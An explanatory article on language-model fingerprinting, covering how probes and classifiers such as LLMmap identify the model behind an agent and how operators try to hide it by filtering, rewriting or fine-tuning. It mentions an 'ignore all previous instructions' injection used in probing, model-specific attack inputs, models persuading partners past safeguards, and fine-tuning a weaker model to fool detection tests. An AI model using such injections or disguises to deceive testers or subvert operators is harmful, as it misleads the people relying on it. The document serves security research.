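# How operators can hide which AI model they run: routing, ensembles, rewriting and limits on probing

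## Why operators hide their models, and how models are recognized

Model fingerprinting is identifying which language model an AI service or agent uses from its behavior alone. A language model is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and an agent is a program that lets such a model act, such as by searching the web, writing to strangers or agreeing to a price. Most people and firms that deploy agents don't train their own model. They rent one from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or download one that its developer has released, and everybody else can rent or download the same one. The operator (the person or firm that deploys the agent) may therefore want to keep the choice of model secret, and the counterparty (whoever deals with the agent) may want to learn it.

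Suppose a buyer sends a shopping agent to find a used folding bicycle for at most $80, and it haggles in ordinary text with the seller's agent. If the seller works out which model drives the buyer's agent, the seller can open an account with that model's developer, write the sort of instructions a bicycle buyer would probably give, and haggle with this copy over the same bicycle a few hundred times before answering the real agent. Without seeing the buyer's instructions or breaking into any system, the seller can learn roughly how large the model's second offer usually is and how many refusals it takes before the model raises its price.

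Agents already trade like this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals, with no human intervention once negotiations began. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reported the launch of a consumer version in September 2026, and it soon topped the App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Businesses started using such agents earlier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese resale site Xianyu.

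Rehearsing against a copy helps only if the copy's choices predict the original's. The most direct evidence that they can comes from a game much simpler than haggling. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play one-shot rounds of matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, so a predictable player loses. Foster randomly split each model's recorded choices into two halves, used the first half to pick the opponent's best reply, and scored that reply against the second. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned roughly 4% to 14% more than it would have against a perfectly unpredictable player, even though the models could call a random-number tool. Against the other two, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The bicycle seller's rehearsal also depends on such habits carrying over from one deployment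 to another, which Foster leaves open.

The other use of an identification is to choose inputs known to work on that particular model. Some weaknesses are specific to one version, so a message that leads one model away from its operator's instructions may do nothing to another. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) points out that a counterparty who knows the version can do all the searching for such inputs on a private copy, or on the developer's own service, and contact the target only at the end. The operator then sees almost nothing of the preparation.

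The counterparty's agent may also adjust to the operator's model without anyone planning it. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models to name another model's family from a single answer. The models did best on their own family and rather badly on others, averaging 34% accuracy for models released before the identifying model's training data ended and 15% for later ones. When told which model their partner was, models explaining a mathematics problem to a weaker partner raised its accuracy by up to 10%, and models trying to talk a partner out of its safeguards also became better at it. An operator that hides its model therefore loses some of this help when the other side means well.

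### Why a model has a fingerprint

A language model builds its answer in steps, each of which adds one token, usually a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to these token probabilities. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities, called "logprobs", along with the text. A probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69, and 0.01 becomes −4.6. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities less or more even before the draw.

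A model's next-word probabilities come from training, first on a huge body of text and then on feedback about tone, layout and what to refuse. Developers make different choices at both stages, so their models end up with different probabilities for the same next word. Drawing each word at random does not hide these differences, because the probabilities stay the same from one draw to the next. Suppose one model, asked to name a smell, answers "petrichor" six times in ten, and another does so once in ten. A single "petrichor" multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by six, and a second one, in a fresh conversation, brings the factor to thirty-six. A fingerprint is any pattern in a model's answers or actions that distinguishes it from other models.

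Refusals are among the clearest examples. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and each model has its own stock phrases for doing so. These phrases change little when an operator adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Models also show patterns in their choices. When the payoffs in Foster's game gave no reason to prefer either option, Google's Gemma 4 picked the option listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves, and the buyer's average share of the gains from trade was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen.

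Models can be recognized from the layout, grammar, meaning and wording of their ordinary prose. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, each from a different family, and trained simple classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to tell the answers apart. A classifier that used only length, layout and punctuation identified the right model 52% of the time. Accuracy was 61% with grammar and vocabulary statistics, 66% with a numerical summary of the meaning, and 80% with the actual words and letter sequences. Combining all four raised it to 81%. The same combination was less accurate at distinguishing two versions of Meta's Llama, identifying the right one 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

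That experiment used passive identification, in which the counterparty only observes what the agent does anyway. In active identification, the counterparty sends probes, which are questions asked only to identify the model. Active methods generally need far less text, but the operator may notice the probes.

Either way, the counterparty needs a list of candidate models, or candidate set. The size of this set determines the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. It is 12.5% with eight candidates and 2.4% with 42. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance in the first kind of test described above, between two Llamas, but would be impressive among 42 models. It also matters whether the true model is certain to be on the list. In a closed-set test, it is, and the classifier has trained on every candidate. In an open-set test, the hidden model may be one the classifier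 never trained on, or one missing from the list entirely. In practice, counterparties face the open-set problem whenever a developer releases a new model.

### LLMmap, step by step

LLMmap, published as a preprint in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the baseline for much later work. It is named after Nmap, a tool security testers use to identify a remote computer's operating system by sending it odd packets of data and comparing the replies with a database. A computer gives the same reply every time, but a language model's answers vary with things the counterparty can't see: the random draw, the system prompt and whatever else the operator has built around the model, such as a search step that feeds it documents or an instruction to reason step by step.

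Pasquini and colleagues therefore wanted probes whose answers differ as much as possible, on average, between model versions, but vary as little as possible, on average, when the operator changes the setup around a single version. The obvious probe, asking the model what it is, does poorly on the second criterion because an operator can put a false name in the system prompt. It is also unreliable without any deception. Several models answered that they were ChatGPT, probably because their developers had trained them on ChatGPT's output, and only one of the models tested gave its exact version. Wrong answers can still help distinguish models, though. The smallest of Microsoft's Phi-3 models answered that it was GPT-4, while a larger one correctly answered Phi.

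Other candidate probes included questions about the model's training data, requests meant to prompt a refusal, moral questions with an expected answer ("Is racism wrong?") and sentences that mixed several languages. The researchers collected about 50 probes and used a greedy search, which builds up a set step by step, to choose eight that worked well together. Some questions that revealed little on their own were useful in combination because they helped resolve cases that the stronger ones could not.

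To create the training data, the researchers simulated 75 differently configured applications for each of 42 model versions and sent the eight probes to each application. The setups varied in temperature and the penalty for repeating words, used system prompts from a collection of 60, and in about a fifth of cases added document retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. This produced 3,150 sets of eight answers, each labelled with the true version. The researchers held back half of the system prompts and half of the other templates for testing, so the instructions in the test setups never appeared in training. This part of the design matters most for an operator, because it means that an unusual system prompt alone does little to hide the model.

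An existing embedding model converts each probe and each answer into a vector of 1,024 numbers, giving similar passages similar vectors. LLMmap joins each probe's vector with its answer's vector and compresses the pair to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines all eight compressed pairs, whatever their order, into one vector for the whole interview. A final layer uses this vector to score each of the 42 versions, and LLMmap picks the one with the highest score. The trainable part takes up about 30 megabytes and runs on an ordinary computer.

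With all eight probes, the closed-set classifier identified the exact version 95.3% of the time on average. The first three alone gave about 90%, and using more than eight added little. Accuracy was lowest, around 85%, for Llama 3 70B, which the classifier tended to confuse with a model that another company had made by training Llama 3 further. When the researchers replaced the special probes with 30 everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection, such as requests for a summary or a synonym, and retrained the classifier, accuracy still reached about 90%.

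For the open-set version, the researchers removed the network's last layer and trained the rest on pairs of interviews. The network learned to produce similar vectors for interviews with the same model and dissimilar vectors for interviews with different models, so a vector can serve as a model's signature. To add a newly released model, the counterparty interviews it and stores its signature in a database, without retraining the network. To identify a hidden model, the counterparty interviews it and finds the closest stored signature. This was right 91% of the time for versions used in training. In a more informative test, the researchers left one version out of training, added only its signature to the database, and repeated this for each of the 42 versions. Accuracy was then 81%. A separate check for whether a hidden model was in the database at all was right in a little over 82% of cases.

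These figures are out of date. The 42 versions include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all long superseded, and the researchers simulated the applications themselves. Later methods are no weaker, however. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using forty one-word answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) introduced probes that depend on the hidden model's earlier answers, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) addressed the narrower task of checking whether a service runs the model it advertises.

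### Counterparties that adapt

All of the accuracies so far are for operators who made no effort to hide their models. If the same classifier becomes less accurate once a defense is switched on, this is weak evidence that the defense works. The classifier was trained on answers produced without the defense, so it may fail even if the new answers still contain identifying information in a different form.

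If an operator's software replaced every letter "e" with a "3", a classifier that relies on word choice would probably do very badly on the result. But no information would be lost, since anyone can turn each "3" back into an "e", and a classifier trained on the altered text would do about as well as the old one did on the original. Real defenses are subtler, but when one defeats a classifier, only retraining on the altered text can show whether the defense removed the patterns that identify the model or just disguised them.

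An adaptive counterparty is one that knows a defense is in use and retrains its classifier or changes its probes accordingly. This is fairly easy to do because the candidate models are public. The counterparty can rent them, put a similar defense in front of each, and collect new labeled answers for training. It does have to guess what the defense is, so keeping part of the defense secret may delay it. In a trial of countermeasures by Pasquini and colleagues, disguising two kinds of telltale answer cut the prober's accuracy by more than half, until the prober adapted by switching to other kinds of question. A defense that researchers have tested only against an unprepared classifier has therefore not been shown to work. It may stop a casual prober with an off-the-shelf tool, but the bicycle seller has money at stake and so has more reason to adapt.

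A fair test also compares accuracy with chance. If a defense cuts the seller's accuracy among 42 candidate models from 95% to 40%, the seller is still right about 17 times as often as it would be by guessing at random. The seller doesn't need to be certain, either. If the evidence leaves three plausible models, the seller can rehearse against all three with about three times as much work.

An operator who still wants to hide its model has several options. The lightest is to replace only the telltale answers, such as refusals and statements about the model's origin. A rewriting filter, explored in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), goes further by having a second model reword everything the first one writes. Mixed routing sends each request to one of several models, chosen with fixed probabilities, while an ensemble has several models jointly produce a single answer.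 The operator can also withhold token probabilities that the service would otherwise return, and screen or limit questions that look like probes. Agents that browse websites need further disguise, because their clicks and pauses can identify the model even when it writes nothing.

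## Blocking or replacing telltale answers

Pasquini and colleagues built the lightest of these defenses and tested it against LLMmap. They assumed that the operator knows in advance what kinds of probe the counterparty will send, which is a large advantage. Even so, refusing a list of known questions does little. The counterparty can rephrase a question, and LLMmap will still work because its classifier takes the question as input along with the answer. The counterparty can also replace "How to build a bomb?" with "How to kill a person?" and retrain the classifier.

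Instructing the model to give a false name isn't much safer. LLMmap starts its questions about identity with a prompt injection, made up of a string of stray brackets and an order to ignore all previous instructions. Adding this to the question of who created the model raised the classifier's accuracy by 4%, because the answers then depended less on the operator's system prompt.

The researchers got the best results by checking the model's answers before the counterparty saw them. The operator's software flags an answer if it contains all or part of a model's or developer's name, such as "Phi" or "Google", or a phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide". Pasquini and colleagues chose these two giveaways because the probes that draw them out were their most effective, and because a simple word search finds them fairly reliably. In one version of the defense, the software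 replaces every flagged answer with "I cannot answer that." In the other, it picks one of the study's 42 models at random and sends that model's answer to the same question instead.

Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy from 95% to below 48%. That is a large effect for a filter that targets only three of the eight probes, the ones that ask who created the model, how to build a bomb, and exactly which model it is. But the first two are the strongest of the eight.

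Borrowed answers lowered accuracy further than the fixed sentence did. The fixed sentence only removes evidence, and the classifier can still use the other answers. A borrowed answer adds false evidence, so if the hidden model is a Llama and the borrowed answer names Anthropic, the classifier will probably count it in favor of Claude.

I expect this advantage to shrink against a counterparty that retrains, though Pasquini and colleagues do not report training LLMmap on defended answers. If every hidden model's reply to "Who created you?" comes from the same random pool, a retrained classifier will probably learn to ignore that reply, as it would the fixed sentence. Borrowing would keep a smaller advantage, because the fixed sentence reveals that the filter has flagged something, and whether a model refuses a given question is itself a clue. A borrowed answer hides this, at least until the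 counterparty asks the same question in five fresh conversations and hears about four different developers.

The word lists also have gaps. Some models name the wrong developer, so a list containing only the true name would miss a very distinctive mistake. A dictionary of refusal phrases like "I cannot provide" would also miss the reply of one medical version of Llama, which answers the bomb question with "I must emphasize that" and a warning that such instructions are illegal.

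### Probes that the filter doesn't catch

Pasquini and colleagues then tested how a counterparty could get around the defense. They replaced the harmful requests and the questions about identity with other kinds of probe from their collection. Accuracy against the defended application returned to about what the original eight probes had achieved without a defense.

These other probes work because answers other than names and refusals can also identify a model. When asked for the size of its training set, a model often makes up a figure, and different models make up different figures. When greeted in a mix of English, French and Spanish, one model may answer in English and another in Spanish. The operator could filter such answers too, but every addition to the filter blocks something that honest users want. Blocking the moral questions, for example, would stop the agent from answering whether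 racism is wrong. *AdaptPrint* generates its probes during the interview, so the operator doesn't even have a fixed list of questions to study.

The counterparty can also identify a model without special probes. LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy with everyday requests from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions written for training language models. Pasquini and colleagues drew three separate sets of 30 requests at random, including "Recommend a movie for me" and a request to name two nations that compete in the FIFA World Cup. Each request reveals less than a purpose-built probe, so the counterparty needs more of them. But a filter that checks for names and refusals will almost never flag the answers, and if the counterparty draws a new set for each target, its questions look just like those of an honest user.

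Changing the questions requires new training data. At the scale of LLMmap's original training set, which covered 42 model versions in 75 setups each, 30 new questions would require 94,500 answers. That would be a lot of work for someone negotiating over one bicycle, but not for a firm that negotiates all day.

The counterparty may not need to repeat this work for every set. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify a model from a single answer to an ordinary prompt. It was right 97.1% of the time among five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where chance is 20%. Newer models have since replaced all five, but the classifiers also worked on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on. Among four smaller models, a classifier trained on answers to mostly synthetic conversations was right 92.4% of the time on answers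 to real users' messages. Limiting answers to one short paragraph reduced accuracy among these four only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and requiring plain text reduced it to 91.4%. With only the first token of an answer, accuracy was still about 50%. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where chance is 25%.

A filter helps little against this method, as an experiment on a related kind of deception shows. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied sellers of model access who advertise a strong model but serve a weaker, cheaper one. In one comparison setup, a small program recognized likely probes and passed them to the strong model, while the weak model answered everything else. This resembles borrowing answers, except that the borrowed answers always come from the same model. When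 both models were Qwens, LLMmap misidentified the service as the strong model in 70% of tests, up from 4% without the filter. Against a classifier like Sun and colleagues', which uses ordinary prompts, the deception's success rate was 7.4% with or without the filter. The filter also failed completely against LLMmap when the two models came from different families.

So the filter can stop a counterparty that runs LLMmap as downloaded, but probably not one that has read the paper. To do better, the operator has to change ordinary answers too, for example with the rewriting filter from *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*.

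### Are fingerprints inseparable from function?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude from these results that no practical defense is likely to fully hide a model while preserving its usefulness. They argue that a model's fingerprint comes from how it behaves, so changing that behavior enough to hide the model would also change what makes it useful.

They contrast this with operating systems, which Nmap recognizes from small differences in how computers format their packets. The rules for network traffic leave some details open, such as the order of a packet's optional settings. Each system's programmers made their own choices, and the receiving computer works equally well with any of them. *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Smart, Malan and Jahanian, 2000) therefore uses a "scrubber", a machine between a network and the internet that standardizes outgoing packets. It puts the optional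 settings in a fixed order, shifts each connection's sequence numbers by a random amount, and cuts error messages to the same length. Nmap correctly identified a test computer running FreeBSD without the scrubber, but returned 14 wrong guesses with it. The network carried 86.86 megabits per second with the scrubber and 87.06 without, a difference within the margin of error.

The contrast is real but a matter of degree. Smart and colleagues had no general way to hide differences in timing, such as how a computer recovers from a lost packet, and warned that one of their changes could interfere with how computers find the largest packet a route will carry. Pasquini and colleagues cite *A practical approach for defeating Nmap OS-Fingerprinting* (Barroso Berrueta, 2003) for the idea that standardizing is harmless. Barroso Berrueta got Nmap to mistake a Linux server for a Sega Dreamcast game console,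 but cautioned that such disguises can slow a system down, break ordinary connections, or weaken security if the imitated system is less secure.

The argument about language models also has a gap, because it doesn't show that changing a model's behavior always makes it less useful. Hiding a model does require changing its behavior, since a defended service that gave exactly the same answers as the bare model, with the same probabilities, would be exactly as identifiable. But customers only need equally good answers, and most requests have many of those. The buyer of the folding bicycle doesn't care whether the agent writes "Would you consider $60?" or "I can offer $60."

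The paper's appendix gives some evidence on this. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with five public variants that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. They averaged each model's LLMmap signature over 25 setups and measured how far each variant's signature was from the original's. The closest variant was one whose developers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which drastically changes what the model will do but affects its answers to few of the probes. The farthest was UltraMedical, the medical version with the unusual refusals.

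Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to broad fine-tuning, which alters answers of every kind. But the most striking change they found in UltraMedical was that it now named OpenAI as its developer. That claim doesn't help it answer medical questions, so at least part of the fingerprint changed for reasons unrelated to the model's medical function.

A changed signature may still be closer to the original model's than to any other's, but the appendix doesn't test this. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tests it on a different group of modified models, and LLMmap ranked the correct parent model first for only 5 of 22 and among the top three for 11. As far as the reported setup shows, none of these modifications was meant to hide the model, so fine-tuning seems to disguise a model fairly well even by accident. If an operator fine-tunes privately, the seller also can't rent an exact copy, though the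 parent may still bargain in much the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested deliberate disguise and worked out part of the theory. A language model computes by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. Let *R* be the difference between one matrix in the strong model and its counterpart in the weak one. Low-rank fine-tuning, which takes little compute, can add only a correction of limited rank *r*, which can adjust the output in at most *r* independent directions. The best such correction leaves a worst-case error of σ<sub>*r*+1</sub>(*R*), the (*r*+1)th largest singular value of *R*. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. If *R* has a rank greater than *r*, this error is above zero, so the weak model cannot imitate the strong one perfectly.

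But a tester sees the output only through a classifier. If the classifier multiplies the output by a matrix *C*, the error the tester can detect is σ<sub>*r*+1</sub>(*C*<sup>T</sup>*R*), which is zero whenever *C* has rank *r* or less. Roughly, a provider that can make *r* corrections can satisfy a tester that measures only *r* things. This result covers a single matrix, not a whole model, so the experiments matter more.

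In experiments, fine-tuning led LLMmap to mistake the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter version in 95% of tests, up from 12%. LLMmap recognized the real larger model in 92%. The small model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 10.7% to 8.7%. The disguise worked less well against other detection methods. A classifier using ordinary prompts identified the disguised model as the larger one 59% of the time, and a statistical comparison of whole samples of text did so 23% of the time. Imitating a model from another family usually failed against LLMmap, with success rates of 0% and 6%. An operator that wants only to avoid recognition has an easier task, though, because it doesn't have to pass for any particular model.

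Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Pasquini and colleagues make. Hiding a model has drawbacks, and they grow with the number and variety of tests the disguise must withstand. The researchers' argument is strongest when the telltale behavior is what the operator is paying for. An agent could send its offers on a fixed form, such as "Offer: $62", and lose little, but the model would still determine the sequence of offers, which is what the bicycle seller wants to rehearse against.

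### What the replacements cost

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that altering answers reduces what an application can do but did not measure how much. The most obvious loss is in ordinary refusals. The filter can't distinguish a prober from a customer who asks for something the model won't provide, so both receive the same bare sentence.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people react to such sentences. Each of 599 participants read 18 questions with answers, and none, two or four of the answers were refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with "I'm unable to answer that question" averaged about 1.2, lower than for false answers, even though participants recognized the false answers as less accurate. When there were two refusals, adding a brief reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the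 improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A fixed sentence therefore leaves out the explanation when it would help most, which is when refusals are rare. Refusals did not make participants noticeably less satisfied with the other answers. The study used factual questions and explanations about missing or conflicting information, so the figures may differ for harmful requests.

An operator could avoid some of this by instructing the model to refuse less bluntly. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes "partial compliance", in which a model gives general information on the topic but not the specific help requested, and doesn't say it is refusing. This kind of answer has no stock phrase to flag, but it is also a longer sample of the model's own prose.

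For an agent that haggles, false alarms are worse than clumsy refusals, because the agent often has to turn offers down. If the dictionary includes "I'm not able to", the filter will replace a good reply such as "I'm not able to go above $70" with "I cannot answer that." If the dictionary includes developers' names, the agent can't discuss a Google phone. A narrower dictionary causes fewer false alarms but misses more giveaways.

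The second model also needs the whole conversation and the buyer's private instructions, or its replacement answer may contradict what the agent has already said. Even with both, it may bargain differently. Suppose the seller asks, in one message, who made the agent and whether it would pay $75. The first model names its developer and declines the price, the filter flags the name, and the second model's replacement answer accepts the price. The operator could prevent this by replacing only the sentence about the developer, but the rest of the message would still be in the first model's words.

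Each replacement also takes time and money. The software must wait for the complete answer before checking it, so the agent can't send text as the model writes it. If the software substitutes another model's answer, the operator pays for both. To use a pool as varied as the one in the experiment, the operator would also need access to dozens of models and might have to share its customers' conversations with several outside companies.

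## Rewriting every answer with a second model

A rewriting filter has a second model reword every answer before the counterparty sees it, whereas replacing only refusals and statements about the model's origin leaves every other answer in the first model's own words. The first model still determines the offer, so the buyer's agent still bids $62 for the folding bicycle, but the second model words the message.

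Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tested this defense against LLMmap at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They used nine small open models: three versions of Mistral 7B, two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1, and one model each from the Qwen2, Aya, SmolLM2 and SOLAR families. Without the defense, they ran LLMmap on each model 20 times. It identified eight of the models every time and SmolLM2 18 times.

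For each interview with the filter on, the software drew the filter model at random from the eight models not being interviewed, so no model reworded its own answers. The filter model received the counterparty's question, the original answer and one of seven instructions, which ranged from two sentences to several paragraphs. Each of the nine models gave 20 interviews under each instruction, for a total of 180 interviews per instruction.

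### Scoring the filter

A filter could defeat LLMmap by replacing every answer with nonsense, so Kurian and colleagues also measured how much of the meaning survived. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embedding vectors of two texts point in the same direction. For vectors *a* and *b*, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

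The filtered answers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.944 to 0.968, depending on the instruction. Embedding models often give even unrelated passages a similarity well above 0, so these scores are weaker evidence of close similarity than they may seem.

Each instruction's overall score is the average of the similarity and the share of interviews in which LLMmap failed:

Score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − identification rate)

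The best instruction told the filter model that it was taking part in a "red-teaming simulation", a staged attack for testing security, and should subtly disguise the answer. LLMmap then identified the original model in 24.4% of interviews, and the average similarity was 0.956. The score averages that similarity with the share of interviews in which LLMmap failed, so it is 0.5 × 0.956 + 0.5 × 0.756 = 0.856. A service with no filter would score about 0.51, since its answers match themselves perfectly and LLMmap almost always identifies them. Similarity hardly affected the ranking, because the gap between the highest and lowest similarity changes the score by only 0.012, compared with 0.115 for the gap in identification.

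The worst instruction asked for changes "only where necessary", and LLMmap was still right 47.4% of the time. With both the longest and the shortest instructions, LLMmap was right 31.1% of the time. Each instruction was tested in 180 interviews, so the best one's lead over the runner-up, which reduced LLMmap's accuracy to 30.5%, could easily be luck, but its lead over the worst could not. Accuracy also varied by model, from 5% to 45%, and SOLAR was the hardest to hide.

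These rates are still above chance. Chance is 11% for a counterparty that knows the model is one of the nine, and far lower for one choosing from LLMmap's full list. In another 15.2% to 20% of interviews, LLMmap identified the filter model instead.

Kurian and colleagues warn that a pattern may emerge if the counterparty repeats the test. At the best instruction's average rate, the original model's name would come up about five times in 20 interviews. The filter models' names would come up three or four times in total, spread over eight models because the software drew a new one for each interview. The original would therefore stand out unless LLMmap's other mistakes clustered on one name. A single fixed filter model would hide the original better, since its name would come up nearly as often as the original's.

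A weak rewriter may barely disturb LLMmap. In a small test in *AttnDiff* (2026), WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, reworded the answers of Meta's CodeLlama. The similarity between CodeLlama's LLMmap signature and the reference signature fell only from 0.954 to 0.948. It fell further for another model, from 0.923 to between 0.885 and 0.893. Kurian and colleagues expect the choice of filter model to matter but did not compare filter models systematically.

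### Learning which questions to ask

The same researchers also tried to help the counterparty by finding a set of probes smaller than LLMmap's eight. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 50 candidate questions about the model's own training, its technical abilities and contested subjects such as a global wealth tax. They then collected roughly 33,000 answers from the nine models under 75 combinations of temperature and repetition penalty.

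A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, chose among the questions. It assembled a set one question at a time. A fresh copy of LLMmap's classifier was then trained on the answers to that set, and the reward was higher for greater accuracy and lower for using many questions. After about 7,000 attempts, the program had arrived at a set of three questions.

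Those three questions identified the right model in 169 of 180 interviews (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions drawn at random from the same 50. Much of the difference came from SmolLM2, which the chosen questions identified in 13 of 20 interviews and the random ones in 5. The random questions did slightly better on the larger Gemma. The random set's high score suggests that most of the 50 questions were fairly revealing. Both figures come from an easier test than LLMmap's original one, which had 42 candidates and also varied the system prompt.

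The filter was also less effective against the learned questions than the main results would suggest. The classifier correctly identified each model in 5 to 15 of 20 interviews, or 25% to 75% of the time. This may be partly because it had only nine models to choose from. Kurian and colleagues report no retraining on filtered answers in either experiment, so all their figures describe a counterparty that doesn't know about the filter.

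### Classifiers trained on reworded text

A few months earlier, Sun and colleagues had trained classifiers on reworded answers to find out whether models differ only in style or also in content. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reword the answers of their five chat models, then trained a new classifier on the results. It identified the original model from a single reworded answer 91.4% of the time, compared with about 97% for unaltered answers and 20% by chance. Accuracy was about the same, 91.8%, when the answers were translated into Chinese. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph lowered accuracy much further, to 58.1%. Four smaller models gave nearly identical results.

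*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, testing classifiers on the same kinds of rewriting with and without preparation. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, wrote summaries of companies' financial risks. Other models then rewrote the summaries in four ways: translating them into another language and back, paraphrasing them, imitating the style of human-written company filings, or rewording them specifically to make the source harder to identify. The last method, which Armstrong calls "generic evasion", is closest to the Oak Ridge filter. The rewriting model had information that somebody might analyze the style, but no access to the classifier.

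The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses short sequences of letters. Chance is 14.3%.

| Kind of rewriting | Trained on original text only | Trained on all four kinds | Trained on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitated style | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Generic evasion | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

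Generic evasion hides almost nothing once the classifier is retrained, though it seems to work fairly well against the unprepared classifier. The last column matters most to an operator who hopes to keep the filter's instruction secret, because it shows that the classifier did nearly as well on a kind of rewriting it had never seen. Armstrong cautions that all four kinds are closely related and that the result may not extend to a very different kind. The texts were also all of one type, and the test doesn't separately measure what happens when the counterparty guesses the wrong rewriting model.

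Imitating a style misled unprepared classifiers the most. It cut a neural network's accuracy from 96.0% to 9.4%, which is below chance. When Armstrong let a classifier decline to answer if it was unsure, it still gave a single wrong name for 40.8% of the restyled passages, but for only 0.3% of the paraphrased ones. A bicycle seller given a wrong name would confidently rehearse against the wrong model.

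An operator can even choose which model the rewritten text is mistaken for. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a small model to rewrite summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok or GPT to resemble those of another of the four. Classifiers that were right 85.9% of the time on the original summaries attributed 60.8% of the rewritten ones to the intended model and only about 14% to the true source. Random errors would have left accuracy at chance, which is 25%, so the lower figure means that the rewritten text still carries information about its source. Yuan and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on the rewritten summaries, and Armstrong's results suggest that doing so would undo much of the disguise.

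Modarres and colleagues found a larger effect that remained even after they, too, retrained their classifier for each version of the text. Its accuracy among eight models, where chance was 12.5%, fell from 81.4% to 71.9% when GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer. It fell to 55.9% when they also cut the opening and closing words and removed all formatting, punctuation and capital letters. One likely reason for the larger effect is that Modarres and colleagues had only about 640 training answers per model, while Sun and colleagues had 10,000 and found that accuracy kept improving up to about that number. Their prompts were also more varied than Armstrong's. Rewriting therefore makes the counterparty's work harder, and a counterparty that can't collect thousands of examples may not fully recover the lost accuracy.

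### Why the fingerprint survives

Part of the explanation is that a good rewriter preserves much of what identifies a model. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text in their chat models' answers with "xxx", leaving only the headings, lists, bold type and similar elements, and a classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time. Several of the Oak Ridge instructions told the filter model to keep the structure of the original answer, which would preserve this evidence. An operator could easily have the software remove headings and bold type too, but could not easily remove punctuation, as Modarres and colleagues did in their harshest test.

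Rewriting also preserves the choice of content. One model explains the background to a question while another gives only the main points, and a faithful rewrite keeps that difference. Translating the answers into Chinese replaced nearly every word but barely lowered accuracy, which supports this explanation. Summarizing them, which drops much of the detail, lowered accuracy most.

The rewriter also seems to leave only a weak fingerprint. Modarres and colleagues had each model reword passages supplied by the user. Their classifier, trained on other kinds of prompts, identified the model only 35.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for explanations and 95.3% for arguments and advice. A model has few choices to make when the content is already decided, which may be why LLMmap identified the filter model less often than the original model in the Oak Ridge experiment.

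The classifier did much worse on short texts, which helps an operator whose agent haggles. Given a 50-word excerpt of a paraphrased and stripped answer, it was right only 22% to 27% of the time. A bargaining message is often shorter than that, although the seller can combine everything the agent writes over a long negotiation. Paraphrasing also makes closely related models hard to distinguish, so the seller may learn the model's family but not its version. Accuracy in telling the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 62.1% to 55.8%, where chance is 50%.

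None of this hides the sequence of offers, which a faithful filter passes on unchanged.

### Delay and expense

Rewriting requires generating every answer twice. Like the filter for telltale answers, it also prevents streaming (showing words as the model produces them).

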